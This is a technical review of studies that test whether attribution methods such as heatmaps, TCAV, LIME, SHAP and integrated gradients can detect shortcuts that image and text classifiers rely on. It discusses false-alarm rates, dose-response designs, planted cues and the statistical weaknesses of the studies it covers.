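The false-alarm rate strongly affects the share of flags that are correct because clean models are so much more common than models with shortcuts. The rate would have to fall to 4.2% for half of the flags to be correct. Five false alarms in 50 models are also compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%, which puts the share of correct flags between roughly 16% and 56%. Nobody knows how common shortcuts are in real models, so testers should repeat the calculation for several plausible values of b.

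### Counting models rather than images

A claim that a tool finds shortcuts covers models nobody has tested yet, so each trained model counts as one case. A thousand heatmaps from one clean model show how the tool behaves on that model. If training happened to make the model slightly sensitive to bright corners, all thousand heatmaps may share the same error.

Positively correlated results from the same model provide less information than independent results. If testers use n images in total, with m from each model, and results from the same model have a correlation of r, then by a standard formula the n images are equivalent to about n / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. With 10 models, 100 images from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

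When Rahman and colleagues retrained an architecture from different random starts, the effect of pigmentation varied with a standard deviation of 0.73 on the scale of the classifier's raw output. The margin of error they calculated from the images for a single classifier averaged 0.72, and it included none of the variation from retraining. Their significance test treated each series of generated images as a separate case. On the classifiers with shuffled labels, it marked 13% of the results as positive and significant. The test may have correctly detected that a particular classifier responded to a feature, but this was not evidence that training on melanoma had caused the response.

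Retrained models are not fully independent cases either. For one check, the group built 12 classifiers with known targets, four for each of three clinical features. The four classifiers for each feature shared the same training images. The tool found the target in all 12, which the researchers count as success on three features. By the same reasoning, 50 networks trained on one hospital tag are good evidence about that tag but much weaker evidence about shortcuts in general.

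Testing a tool on only a few models leaves its error rates uncertain, even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose a tool raises no false alarms on 20 clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 14%, so testers can't rule out rates up to about 14% with 95% confidence. They would need 59 clean models without a false alarm to rule out a rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

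### The threshold trade-off in one study

Lowering the threshold for flagging a shortcut catches more shortcuts but also raises more false alarms. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results at three thresholds for counterfactual modality attribution, which explains classifiers that take an image and a text together. The method first searches for a similar image and text that change the predicted class. It then restores the original image, the original text, or both, and records the original class's score each time.

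Suppose the score is −2 with both the image and the text altered, 3 with only the image restored, −1 with only the text restored, and 4.5 with both restored. The image contributes 3 − (−2) = 5 and the text contributes −1 − (−2) = 1. Together they account for 6 of the total rise of 6.5, and the remaining 0.5 is an interaction between them. The method compares the two contributions and the interaction with those of a reference set of inputs, and ranks the new input by how unusual it is. A rank of 0.10 means that about a tenth of the reference inputs are at least as unusual. At a threshold of 0.10, the method flags every input with that rank or lower.

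The researchers planted a small corner marker in pictures of handwritten digits, a line naming a site in the accompanying text, and a hospital marker in radiology images. They kept a test case only if the classifier had followed the shortcut when the other evidence supported a different answer.

| Share of inputs flagged | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, image shortcut | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
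| Digits, text shortcut | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| Radiology, image shortcut | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, no shortcut (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Radiology, no shortcut (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

A threshold of 0.10 looks clearly better than 0.05, since it caught more shortcuts without producing any false alarms. Raising it to 0.20 improved detection only for text shortcuts and produced the first false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the shortcut is. The site line appeared in 2% of the digit data. At that rate, with a detection rate of 81.0% and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, only about 27% of the flags would be correct.

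The percentages are based on very few inputs. There were 15 digit inputs and 10 radiology inputs without a shortcut, and the researchers explained each three times with different random seeds. The false-alarm rates at 0.20 therefore correspond to two flags in 45 runs and two in 30. Even if the inputs are treated as independent, no false alarms in 15 inputs is compatible with a true rate of 18%, and none in 10 with 26%. The way the threshold works also suggests that the true rate at 0.10 is above zero. About a tenth of the reference inputs fall below that threshold, but at most 4% contain a planted shortcut, so some ordinary inputs must fall below it too.

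The study calculates its rates over individual inputs, comparing those with a cue to those without, on classifiers that had learned the shortcut. The rates measure how well the method picks out predictions that came from a shortcut, but not how often it would flag a model that hadn't learned the shortcut.

The method's AUC for telling inputs with a shortcut from inputs without one was 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the radiology data. An AUC of 1.000 means that some threshold separates the radiology inputs perfectly, but a threshold of 0.20 would still have produced false alarms. A tool can also have a high AUC without identifying the cue. Hasić and colleagues tested a rival method, EAGLE, that reached an AUC of 0.995 on the radiology data. The area shared by the region it highlighted and the hospital marker was only 7% of the two regions combined, compared with 84% for their own method.

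### Dose-response designs

A tool that separates planted models from clean ones may still fail on a model that relies only moderately on a shortcut. Dose-response designs test this intermediate range. Researchers train a series of models, each on data in which the cue accompanies the label more often than in the last, then measure how much each model relies on the cue and check whether the tool's score rises with that reliance.

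A tool's scores have to be compared with the network's measured reliance on a shortcut, because making the shortcut more reliable doesn't always make the network rely on it more. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. It trained four networks on captions with different error rates, then tested them on photographs without captions. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the image however reliable the captions had been, but sometimes used the caption for cucumbers. TCAV's scores closely matched both patterns. A score that rose with the reliability of the captions would have been wrong about the cabs. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) measured reliance more strictly in a similar experiment by testing networks on 200 images per class whose tags contradicted the object shown.

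The dose can also affect a tool's score directly. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a coloured patch to the dog pictures in a training set at 17 rates from 0% to 100%, and trained one network at each rate. Their tool highlights the parts of training images that most influenced a prediction. As the rate rose, the networks increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and a growing share of the tool's top 10% of pixels fell inside the patch. That share could have grown because the patch influenced the networks more, as expected, or because more of the training images had a patch to highlight. Scoring only training images with the patch would separate the two explanations.

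In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite trend, a fall in the credit given to real features. Their method hides the part of an image that shows a concept, such as a smile, and measures the drop in the predicted probability. They added a solid block, with a different colour for each class, to varying shares of the training images and trained a separate classifier for each share. They averaged the size of the attributions to 26 concepts in photographs of faces and 103 in photographs of everyday scenes. These attributions should shrink if a classifier depends more on the block.

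They measured reliance as accuracy on images without the block minus accuracy on a set that contains the block at the training rate. This gap becomes more negative as the block becomes more useful, and a good tool should correlate positively with it. Their method's correlation was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither significant. Three versions of a method that fits a simpler model to imitate the classifier each correlated negatively on at least one of the datasets.

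The paper describes this design in two conflicting ways. The set-up and a table caption give 11 shortcut rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and a correlation with the accuracy gap. The running text gives four rates and a correlation with accuracy on clean images. The reported p-values show that 11 is the correct number of rates. A correlation of 0.27 has a p-value of 0.42 with 11 classifiers, as reported, but would have one of 0.73 with four. With four, even the correlation of 0.85 would not have been significant, with a p-value of 0.15. The p-values can't show whether the researchers used the accuracy gap or accuracy on clean images.

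The accuracy gap is also a flawed measure of reliance, because the share of test images with the block changes with the dose. Suppose every classifier in the series is right 80% of the time without the block and always right with it. At a rate of 10%, a tenth of the test images have the block, so the gap is 2 percentage points. At 100%, the gap is 20 points, although the classifiers all respond to the block in the same way. Testing every classifier on the same images, for example with the wrong block on each, would avoid this problem.

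Even with a better measure, the experiment would not show that the method can find the block, because the experiment never scores the attribution to the block. A method would pass if its attributions merely weakened as the classifier got worse at recognising ordinary images. Tokas and colleagues also describe only one classifier per rate, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary with retraining. The results do show that TCAV and the imitation methods did not consistently follow a large change in the classifiers.

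Dose-response designs can also expose a score that hardly changes when a network's reliance on the shortcut changes. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in data where nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. They then added more exceptions, up to 40% of the training set. Accuracy rose on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender, which indicates that the networks relied less on gender.

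Their tool ranks the regions of an image by attribution and tests whether the ranking correlates with that of a network trained to recognise gender, beyond what a network trained on balanced data would explain. The correlation fell from strongly positive to negative as the exceptions increased. The p-values are two-sided, so a yes-or-no rule should also require a positive correlation. Otherwise it could flag a network that ranks the regions in the opposite order. The AUC of a probe for gender barely changed over the same series. In one architecture it was 0.982 for the most biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one, so any threshold that flagged the first would almost certainly have flagged the second.

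## How well attribution methods find a shortcut that the tester already knows

Since 2019, several groups have run attribution methods on networks that rely on a known cue and measured how much credit the methods gave that cue. The scores range from nearly perfect to barely better than chance, sometimes for the same method. Most of these tests used types of image and text classifiers that were standard before 2021, so the older figures are not error rates for current models.

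### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In the 2020 experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo, Adebayo and colleagues ran 15 attribution methods on a small convolutional network that classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly. They used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare each heatmap with two ideal maps. The first is a mask that is bright over the whole background and dark over the animal. The second is that mask multiplied by the method's own heatmap of the background without an animal, so a method scores higher if it highlights the same parts of the background whether or not an animal is there.

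The table gives average scores over 190 images for seven of the methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those maps. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at a series of images between a blank baseline and the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the real image and the baseline.

| Method | SSIM with the whole background | SSIM with the method's own map of the background |
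|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The two methods that scored worst against one ideal map scored best against the other, probably because squaring makes the faint parts of a heatmap much fainter. For example, a pixel at 30% of the maximum falls to 9%. The result is a mostly dark picture with a few bright spots, which looks nothing like an evenly bright background. Two such pictures resemble each other closely even if their spots are in different places, so VarGrad's 0.98 is weak evidence that it found the background.

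Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the background. They compare the methods' scores with the score for random noise, about 0.000003. Almost any coherent picture would score higher, including a heatmap from a network that ignores the background, so scores from a clean network on the same pictures would have been a better baseline. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a heatmap covering exactly the background traces the animal's outline, so it could come from a network that recognises the animal by its shape.

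The same study tested whether people could use the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings.

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
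|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, participants gave the same median rating to the sound model and the one that relied on the background. The other two methods lowered the second model's ratings, but some participants still recommended it, even though most said that the heatmap had not highlighted the part they expected. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

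The study planted a second kind of fault by flipping 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data. It then compared heatmaps of the same training image from a network that had seen it with the right label and one that had seen it with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the heatmaps would not help anyone find the mislabelled images. This may not reflect a flaw in the methods, because the network trained on flipped labels still classified 88% of test images correctly and may have processed most images much as the other network did. The study also reset networks' weights, a test that belongs with the randomisation checks discussed later.

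### One object, two networks

A heatmap may highlight a cue only because the cue is conspicuous. To test for this, Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained two networks on the same 100,000 pictures. They made the pictures by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Every object appeared equally often in every scene. One network learned to name the object and the other the scene, each with a chance accuracy of 10%.

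| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object is essential to the object network and useless to the other, so a good method should assign it much more importance in the object network. Yang and Kim measure the difference in average attribution between the two networks. TCAV, which uses concept vectors instead of heatmaps, had the largest difference, and Grad-CAM was a close second.

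They also planted a true shortcut by pasting a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest, and trained ten scene networks. In the first network's training pictures, only bamboo forests had the dog. Each later network was trained with the dog in one more kind of scene, until all ten kinds had it and the dog gave no information about the scene. TCAV and Grad-CAM again followed the change best. Guided backpropagation, which changes the gradient calculation to pass only positive signals backwards, highlighted the dog's edges for every network.

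The accuracy losses in this series fall roughly into two groups. When one to six kinds of scene had the dog, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When seven or more had it, the change was between a gain of 1 point and a loss of 2. A high correlation with these losses therefore shows that a method can separate networks that use the dog from networks that don't, but it is only weak evidence that the method can measure how much a network uses the dog.

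One of Yang and Kim's measures of false alarms counts how often the scene network's heatmap assigns less importance to a pasted object than it assigned to the same patch of scene before the object was added. The object should get less, because removing it made the network more confident in most pictures. An uninformative heatmap would pass about half the time. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best.

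For the other measure, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture hardly changed the network's output. In one example, the output changed by 0.2, compared with a total size of 31.9. They then checked whether the attribution to that area changed by more than 10%. Apart from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, most methods gave the area much more credit in over 80% of pictures. Some of this credit may be correct, because the researchers kept only positive attributions. If half of the dog raised the output and the other half lowered it by the same amount, the total would not change, and a method that correctly credited the first half would count as wrong.

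The plain gradient rarely assigned too much importance to the irrelevant dog, but its attributions hardly differed between the two networks. It would therefore rank near the top in a test that measured only false alarms and near the bottom in one that measured only contrast between the networks.

### Cues that the network cannot do without

In the tests on birds and dogs, nobody knew how much of the attribution should have gone to the background. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem with their randomly relabelled bird photographs. The networks they tested had to be using the cue, so nearly all of the attribution should fall on pixels that the cue could have changed.

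None of the five methods tested (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when that region covered 40% of the image. An even heatmap would have placed 40% there, so SHAP's result was about halfway between an even heatmap and a perfect one.

The methods often did better on images with a watermark than on images where its absence was the clue. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and otherwise gives the other answer by default. The tools may also contribute to this difference. LIME, for instance, blanks out patches of the image, which can easily hide a watermark but will rarely create one.

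The researchers then varied how visible each cue was. A good method should give full credit to any cue that the network uses, however faint. SHAP was the only method whose results changed consistently with visibility, and only on watermarks, where it gave more credit to larger text. It is therefore least useful for small watermarks, which people are most likely to miss without help.

Attribution methods can also be checked during training, since a network's accuracy can rise only if it relies more on the cue. SHAP gave watermarks more credit as accuracy rose. For other combinations of method and cue, the trend was weak or noisy.

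In a last experiment on images, Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks after keeping some of the original labels, so that the bird itself was also informative. They compared each method with the minimum share that the Shapley value assigns to the cue. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other cues, which they find worrying because SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. But the comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, because their minimum is calculated by dividing the network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides the network's output on one image, and the two need not agree.

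### Words inserted into text

Attribution methods for text score each word, and they can disagree completely. In one film review, the word "eastwood" had the highest score under one method and the lowest under two others. The example comes from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which tests such methods with made-up words that do not appear in the original data.

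The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one made-up word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another made-up word is also in the text. In the third, the label depends on the order of two made-up words. The researchers copied some of the original texts, inserted the words at random positions, set the labels to match and added the copies to the training data, which grew by 20%. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted one of the words alone into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged, so that a network could not succeed by relying on a single word.

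The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, on each of three datasets: short film reviews, film reviews about ten times as long, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. Every network trained with a planted shortcut was right at least 99.7% of the time on new texts containing the shortcut. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, the networks trained with a shortcut lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average.

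The main measure is the share of planted words that appear among a method's top-scoring words, counting the top one for a one-word shortcut and the top two for a two-word shortcut. In a 20-word review, random scoring would give about 5% for one-word shortcuts and 10% for two-word shortcuts. The table averages the published results over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
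|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 98% | 61% |
| Gradient, average of the components | 42% | 35% |
| Gradient times input | 44% | 82% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 44% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask or unknown-word symbols | 65% | 84% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of padding symbols | 36% | 82% |
| LIME, 3,000 variants per text | 83% | 85% |

The length of the gradient was clearly the best method on BERT and one of the worst on the LSTM. LIME was the only method that did well on both. Success on the simplest shortcut also didn't carry over to the others. On the LSTM, when the shortcut was a single word, gradient times input found it every time in all three datasets, but when a second word had to be present, it found only 35% of the words in long reviews.

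A score of 50% on a two-word shortcut can hide a serious failure, because the method may rank one word at the top and the other far down. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report how far down the ranking a reader must go to find both. In toxic comments where the planted word worked only alongside a second word, a reader using the gradient's length to rank words had to go down 2 words on average for BERT and 26 for the LSTM.

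Each figure comes from one trained network, so how much it would vary with retraining is unknown. The researchers also used the clean networks only to confirm the shortcut and did not score the attribution methods on them. That comparison matters because the planted words are strange, and a method that just highlights strange words would score well. The gradient's poor results on the LSTM show that a high score isn't automatic, but only a test on the clean BERT could show whether the gradient's 98% on the BERT with the shortcut reflects that network's reliance on the planted words.

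Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to some networks' summary of a text and which people often read as explanations. They gave beer reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" for one label and "a" for the other, and retrained a network on the altered reviews. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

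In the next test, only the articles in the first half of each review were informative. The first network trained put all its attention on those articles, which looked like a clear success. Over 11 training runs, though, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When only the articles in the second half were informative, they received 12.0%, slightly less than the useless ones in the first half. Because results varied so much between runs, a tester who trained only one network could have reached very different conclusions depending on the run.

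The group also tested networks in which one part selects some words as the explanation and another part classifies the text from those words alone. When every article was informative, these networks selected the articles almost perfectly. When half of the articles were decoys, a version trained by reinforcement learning selected some decoys and missed some informative articles. The selected words must include every word the classifier used, but they can also include words it ignored.

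### Training images, whole datasets and named patterns

A heatmap of a test image has trouble showing a cue that is missing from that image. Bacha and George get around this by making heatmaps of the training images that influenced the prediction. For the test image and each training image, they calculate the gradient g of the network's error with respect to its weights, which gives the direction in which learning from that image would move the weights. They compare the directions with

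S = cos(g_test, g_train).

Learning from the training image would reduce the error on the test image if S is positive and increase it if S is negative. The heatmap is the derivative of S with respect to the pixels of the training image, so it highlights the parts responsible for the influence.

One test used a network trained to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures. The network mistook a sheep without the square for a cow. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep in that picture. The new method picked out training pictures of sheep with the square, and its heatmaps highlighted the square. This is a single example, and Grad-CAM doesn't always fail in this situation, as Birchfield's demonstration with the white square showed.

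The test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, is larger but still modest. The researchers trained 17 networks with a patch on different shares of the dog pictures. For each network, they examined five pictures of ships with the patch and, for each ship, the ten training images that most strongly pushed the network towards the wrong answer, which makes 50 heatmaps per network.

In a separate check without a shortcut, they kept the 10% of pixels in a training image that their method ranked highest, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The error on the test image fell by 0.156, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.030 to 0.116, calculated as if the 1,000 image pairs were independent. The pairs involve only 50 test images and one network, so the true uncertainty is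 larger.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes OSCAR, a recent tool that combines many heatmaps into one result for a whole dataset. It compares how three networks rank the regions of an image. Besides the faces with blond hair, Achara and colleagues tested it on chest radiographs and brain scans in which disease was correlated with the patient's sex. The face and radiograph sets each had 10,000 training images, only 50 of which broke the pattern. The partial correlation between the suspect network's ranking and that of the sex or gender classifier was between 0.76 and 0.97, and it changed little when the researchers divided the images into regions differently.

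The p-values for these correlations are probably too small. They come from shuffling the regions as if each were independent, but neighbouring regions have similar values because Grad-CAM produces a coarse map that is then enlarged.

Intervening on the network is a better check on the location. The researchers weakened the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut, strengthened those it linked to the real task, and measured accuracy in the group where the network did worst. For comparison, they moved the same weights elsewhere in the image.

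| Data and network | No weighting | OSCAR's weights | Misplaced weights, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Radiographs, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Radiographs, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

On faces, the large gain with ResNet50 is good evidence that OSCAR found regions that mattered to the network. On radiographs, the weights hardly helped. The researchers think that signs of a patient's sex are spread across the whole chest, so there would be no specific region to weaken. The disease, pleural effusion, also has no fixed place in the image. OSCAR needs aligned images, a named attribute, and enough labelled examples to train a balanced network, so it is better suited to auditing a suspected shortcut than to searching for unknown ones.

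Scores for single words or regions describe some shortcuts poorly, such as a tendency to answer "follows from" whenever two sentences share most of their words. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK procedure describes such patterns directly. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then runs the screening and rewriting tests on the classifier.

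UNMASK found the well-known reliance on shared words and on negation without anyone naming them in advance. Retraining the classifiers on groups balanced for the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a test set designed to defeat the shared-words shortcut, which supports the claim that the reliance was real. These results don't give a detection rate, because the shortcuts were natural and nobody knows how many others the classifiers used. For the same reason, the lack of confirmed patterns in the sentiment classifiers could mean either that they used no shortcuts or that the language model proposed the wrong patterns. Planting a few shortcuts and running the whole procedure would help settle this.

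### The studies compared

| Study | Cue | Networks | Measure | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Kim | Objects pasted into scenes | ResNet50 | Credit to the object in two networks | TCAV and Grad-CAM differed most between networks | A network to which the object is useless |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Sky or bamboo background | Small convolutional network | SSIM with a map of the whole background | 0.44 to 0.70 for 13 methods, below 0.08 for two | Random noise |
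| Zhou and colleagues, images | Blur, brightness, hue, noise, watermark | ResNet-34 | Share of credit in the cue's region | SHAP best, with 69% in 40% of the image | An even heatmap |
| Zhou and colleagues, attention | Articles in beer reviews | LSTM with attention | Share of attention on the articles | 8.6% on 7.9% of the words | Even attention |
| Bastings and colleagues | Made-up words | BERT, LSTM | Planted words found at the top | Gradient length 98% on BERT, 61% on the LSTM | Random scores |
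| Achara and colleagues | Gender or sex | ResNet50, InceptionV3 | Partial correlation of region ranks | 0.76 to 0.97 | A network trained on balanced data |
| Bacha and George | Coloured patch | Small convolutional network | Share of top pixels in the patch | Rises with the share of patched images | A network trained without the patch |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Natural patterns in text | BERT, RoBERTa | Change in probability after rewriting | 9 of 10 patterns on BERT, 6 on RoBERTa | The same text without the pattern |

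The results column can't be used to rank the methods, since each study uses its own scale. No study that scores heatmaps or words reports what share of networks with a planted shortcut, and what share of clean networks, a method would flag. However, Yang and Kim, Zhou and colleagues, Achara and colleagues, and Bacha and George compare explanations across networks that differ in how much they rely on the cue.

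### Why the rankings change

How well a method finds a shortcut depends partly on the cue. Plain gradients and LIME score individual pixels, words or patches, so they suit a single cue in one place. They have more trouble with a pair of words, a missing watermark or a change in brightness over a large area.

Architecture matters because many methods use gradients, which behave differently in different networks. Bastings and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has residual connections, which let signals skip layers. A difference in reliance can't explain the reversal in their study, because both networks used the shortcut almost perfectly. With natural shortcuts, it could. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa ignored patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used, although both had learned from the same data. If a method highlighted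 one of these patterns in BERT but not in RoBERTa, both results could be correct.

Integrated gradients also depends on the baseline. For a pixel or word component with value x and baseline value b, its credit is

(x − b) × (average gradient between the baseline and the input).

Integrated gradients gives an input value zero credit if it equals the baseline value, however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, for example, the black letters of a watermark can't receive any credit. On BERT, changing the baseline from padding symbols to mask symbols raised the share of planted words found from 36% to 65%. Increasing the number of steps between the baseline and the input from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

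How the gradient is turned into a single score for each word can matter even more. A text network represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and the gradient has one component for each of them. Suppose a word's gradient has just two components, 3 and −3. Their average is 0, which suggests that the word has no effect, but the length of the vector is about 4.2. On BERT, the choice between average and length separates the best method in the table from one of the worst. Bastings and colleagues think it explains why another group, which used the average, had found only 12–13% of single planted words in film reviews. The length can be used to find a shortcut, although people sometimes reject it because it is never negative and so can't show whether a word counts for or against the label.

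Finally, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of methods. Suppose that a cue covers 5% of an image and each of its pixels receives ten times as much credit as each pixel elsewhere. The cue would be easy to see, and its pixels would rank above all others. Yet it would hold only 34% of the total credit, because it covers so little of the image. This heatmap would therefore score poorly on Zhou and colleagues' measure but perfectly on the measure for planted words.

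Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps of the same clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The heatmaps had an average SSIM of 0.70, which suggests that they are similar, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was 0.001, which suggests that they are unrelated.

### Results that recur

No method does best in every test. Grad-CAM did well with pasted objects, SHAP with altered bird photographs, and the length of the gradient with words in BERT. More consistently, methods do best on a simple cue that is plainly present. Zhou and colleagues found this for watermarks, and Bastings and colleagues for single words. In both studies, results got worse when the cue was absent or had several parts. A method that fails on an obvious planted cue is therefore a bad choice for subtle ones, but success on an obvious cue is only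 weak evidence that the method will find anything harder.

Methods that follow the visible content of an image are also prone to false alarms. Guided backpropagation highlights edges whether or not the network uses them. Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so a bright object can receive a high score just because it is bright. In Yang and Kim's test with the adjusted dog, all three methods assigned the dog extra importance in most pictures.

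Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before any real audit, in which the tester trains networks that are certain to use a known feature and checks that the chosen method highlights it. The evidence supports using the same architecture, baseline and settings as in the audit, and a cue as faint and as complex as the suspected one. It also supports including several retrained networks and a clean one.

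## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

An auditor of a real network rarely knows which cue to check for. A hospital might receive a network that detects arthritis on knee radiographs, with no hint that it relies on a tag. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around this situation. They point out that every kind of explanation they tested requires a choice that only makes sense to someone who already suspects the tag. With a heatmap, the auditor has to pick a tagged radiograph and compute the heatmap for the class that the tag marks. With TCAV, the auditor has to collect pictures of tags. With a method that ranks training images by influence on a prediction, the auditor has to start from a tagged image and then notice that the top-ranked images have tags too.

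An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag can easily miss it. If one radiograph in 50 has a tag, an auditor who inspects 20 random radiographs has a 67% chance of seeing no tag.

### Four measures from the 2022 study

The researchers planted their three cues (the tag, the stripes and the background blur) in the hand radiographs, knee radiographs sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They used two architectures, a small convolutional network and the larger, standard ResNet-50, and trained five networks from different random seeds for each condition. They used the spurious score to classify each network as planted or clean.

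They tested four attribution methods, TCAV, and influence functions, which estimate how much the error on a test image would change if a given training image had more weight in training. They compared the resulting explanations using four measures.

| Measure | What it compares | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal measure (K-SSD) | The planted model's explanation of an input with the cue, and an ideal explanation that credits only the cue | High |
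| Cause-for-concern measure (CCM) | The planted and clean models' explanations of an input without the cue | Low |
| False-alarm measure (FAM) | The planted and clean models' explanations of an input with the cue | Low |
| False-alarm measure with ground truth (FAM-GT) | The clean model's explanation of an input with the cue, and the ideal explanation for the planted model | Low |

CCM covers the case where an auditor has only untagged images. For heatmaps, all four measures use structural similarity (SSIM). These results are for the tag on hand radiographs.

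| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps of both networks resembled the tag, the clean network's only somewhat less. Guided backpropagation had the highest K-SSD and the highest FAM-GT. The overlap was worse on the dog photographs, where K-SSD ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 and FAM-GT from 0.73 to 0.81. A tester who looked only at K-SSD would have counted plain gradients as a success there, although the clean network's maps matched the tag better than the planted network's did (0.76 against 0.71).

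Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. For the blur, K-SSD fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on hand radiographs, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods struggle with cues that people can't easily see. But another table in the paper's appendix, labelled only "SISM-GT", seems to report the same comparison for the blur with values from 0.49 to 0.92, which makes that conclusion less secure.

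TCAV showed a significant difference between the planted and clean networks when the tag or the stripes were among the concepts tested, but not when the blur was. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference for any cue. TCAV also did not indicate that the clean networks relied on the cues, so it seemed less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

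For influence functions, the researchers measured the share of top-ranked training images that belonged to the same class as the test image. This share was higher in the planted networks for images with the cue. People might take a high share as a sign that a network has learned its classes well, so the measure could make them trust a planted network more.

### What the measures can't show

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. But three of the four methods had a CCM between 0.2 and 0.4, which means weak similarity on their own SSIM scale. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the planted and clean networks produced quite different heatmaps for the same untagged radiographs, which should be cause for concern. Only guided backpropagation, with a CCM of 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion.

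The researchers do not report a comparison between two clean networks trained from different seeds. If the heatmaps from two such networks also had an SSIM of about 0.37, the differences between planted and clean networks would be ordinary variation from retraining, and the methods really would have revealed nothing. If two clean networks scored 0.90, a score of 0.37 between planted and clean networks would be a strong warning. The researchers had five networks for each condition and could have made this comparison, but they report only averages over the five. Their baseline, as in their 2020 study, is random noise, which gives an SSIM below 0.00023.

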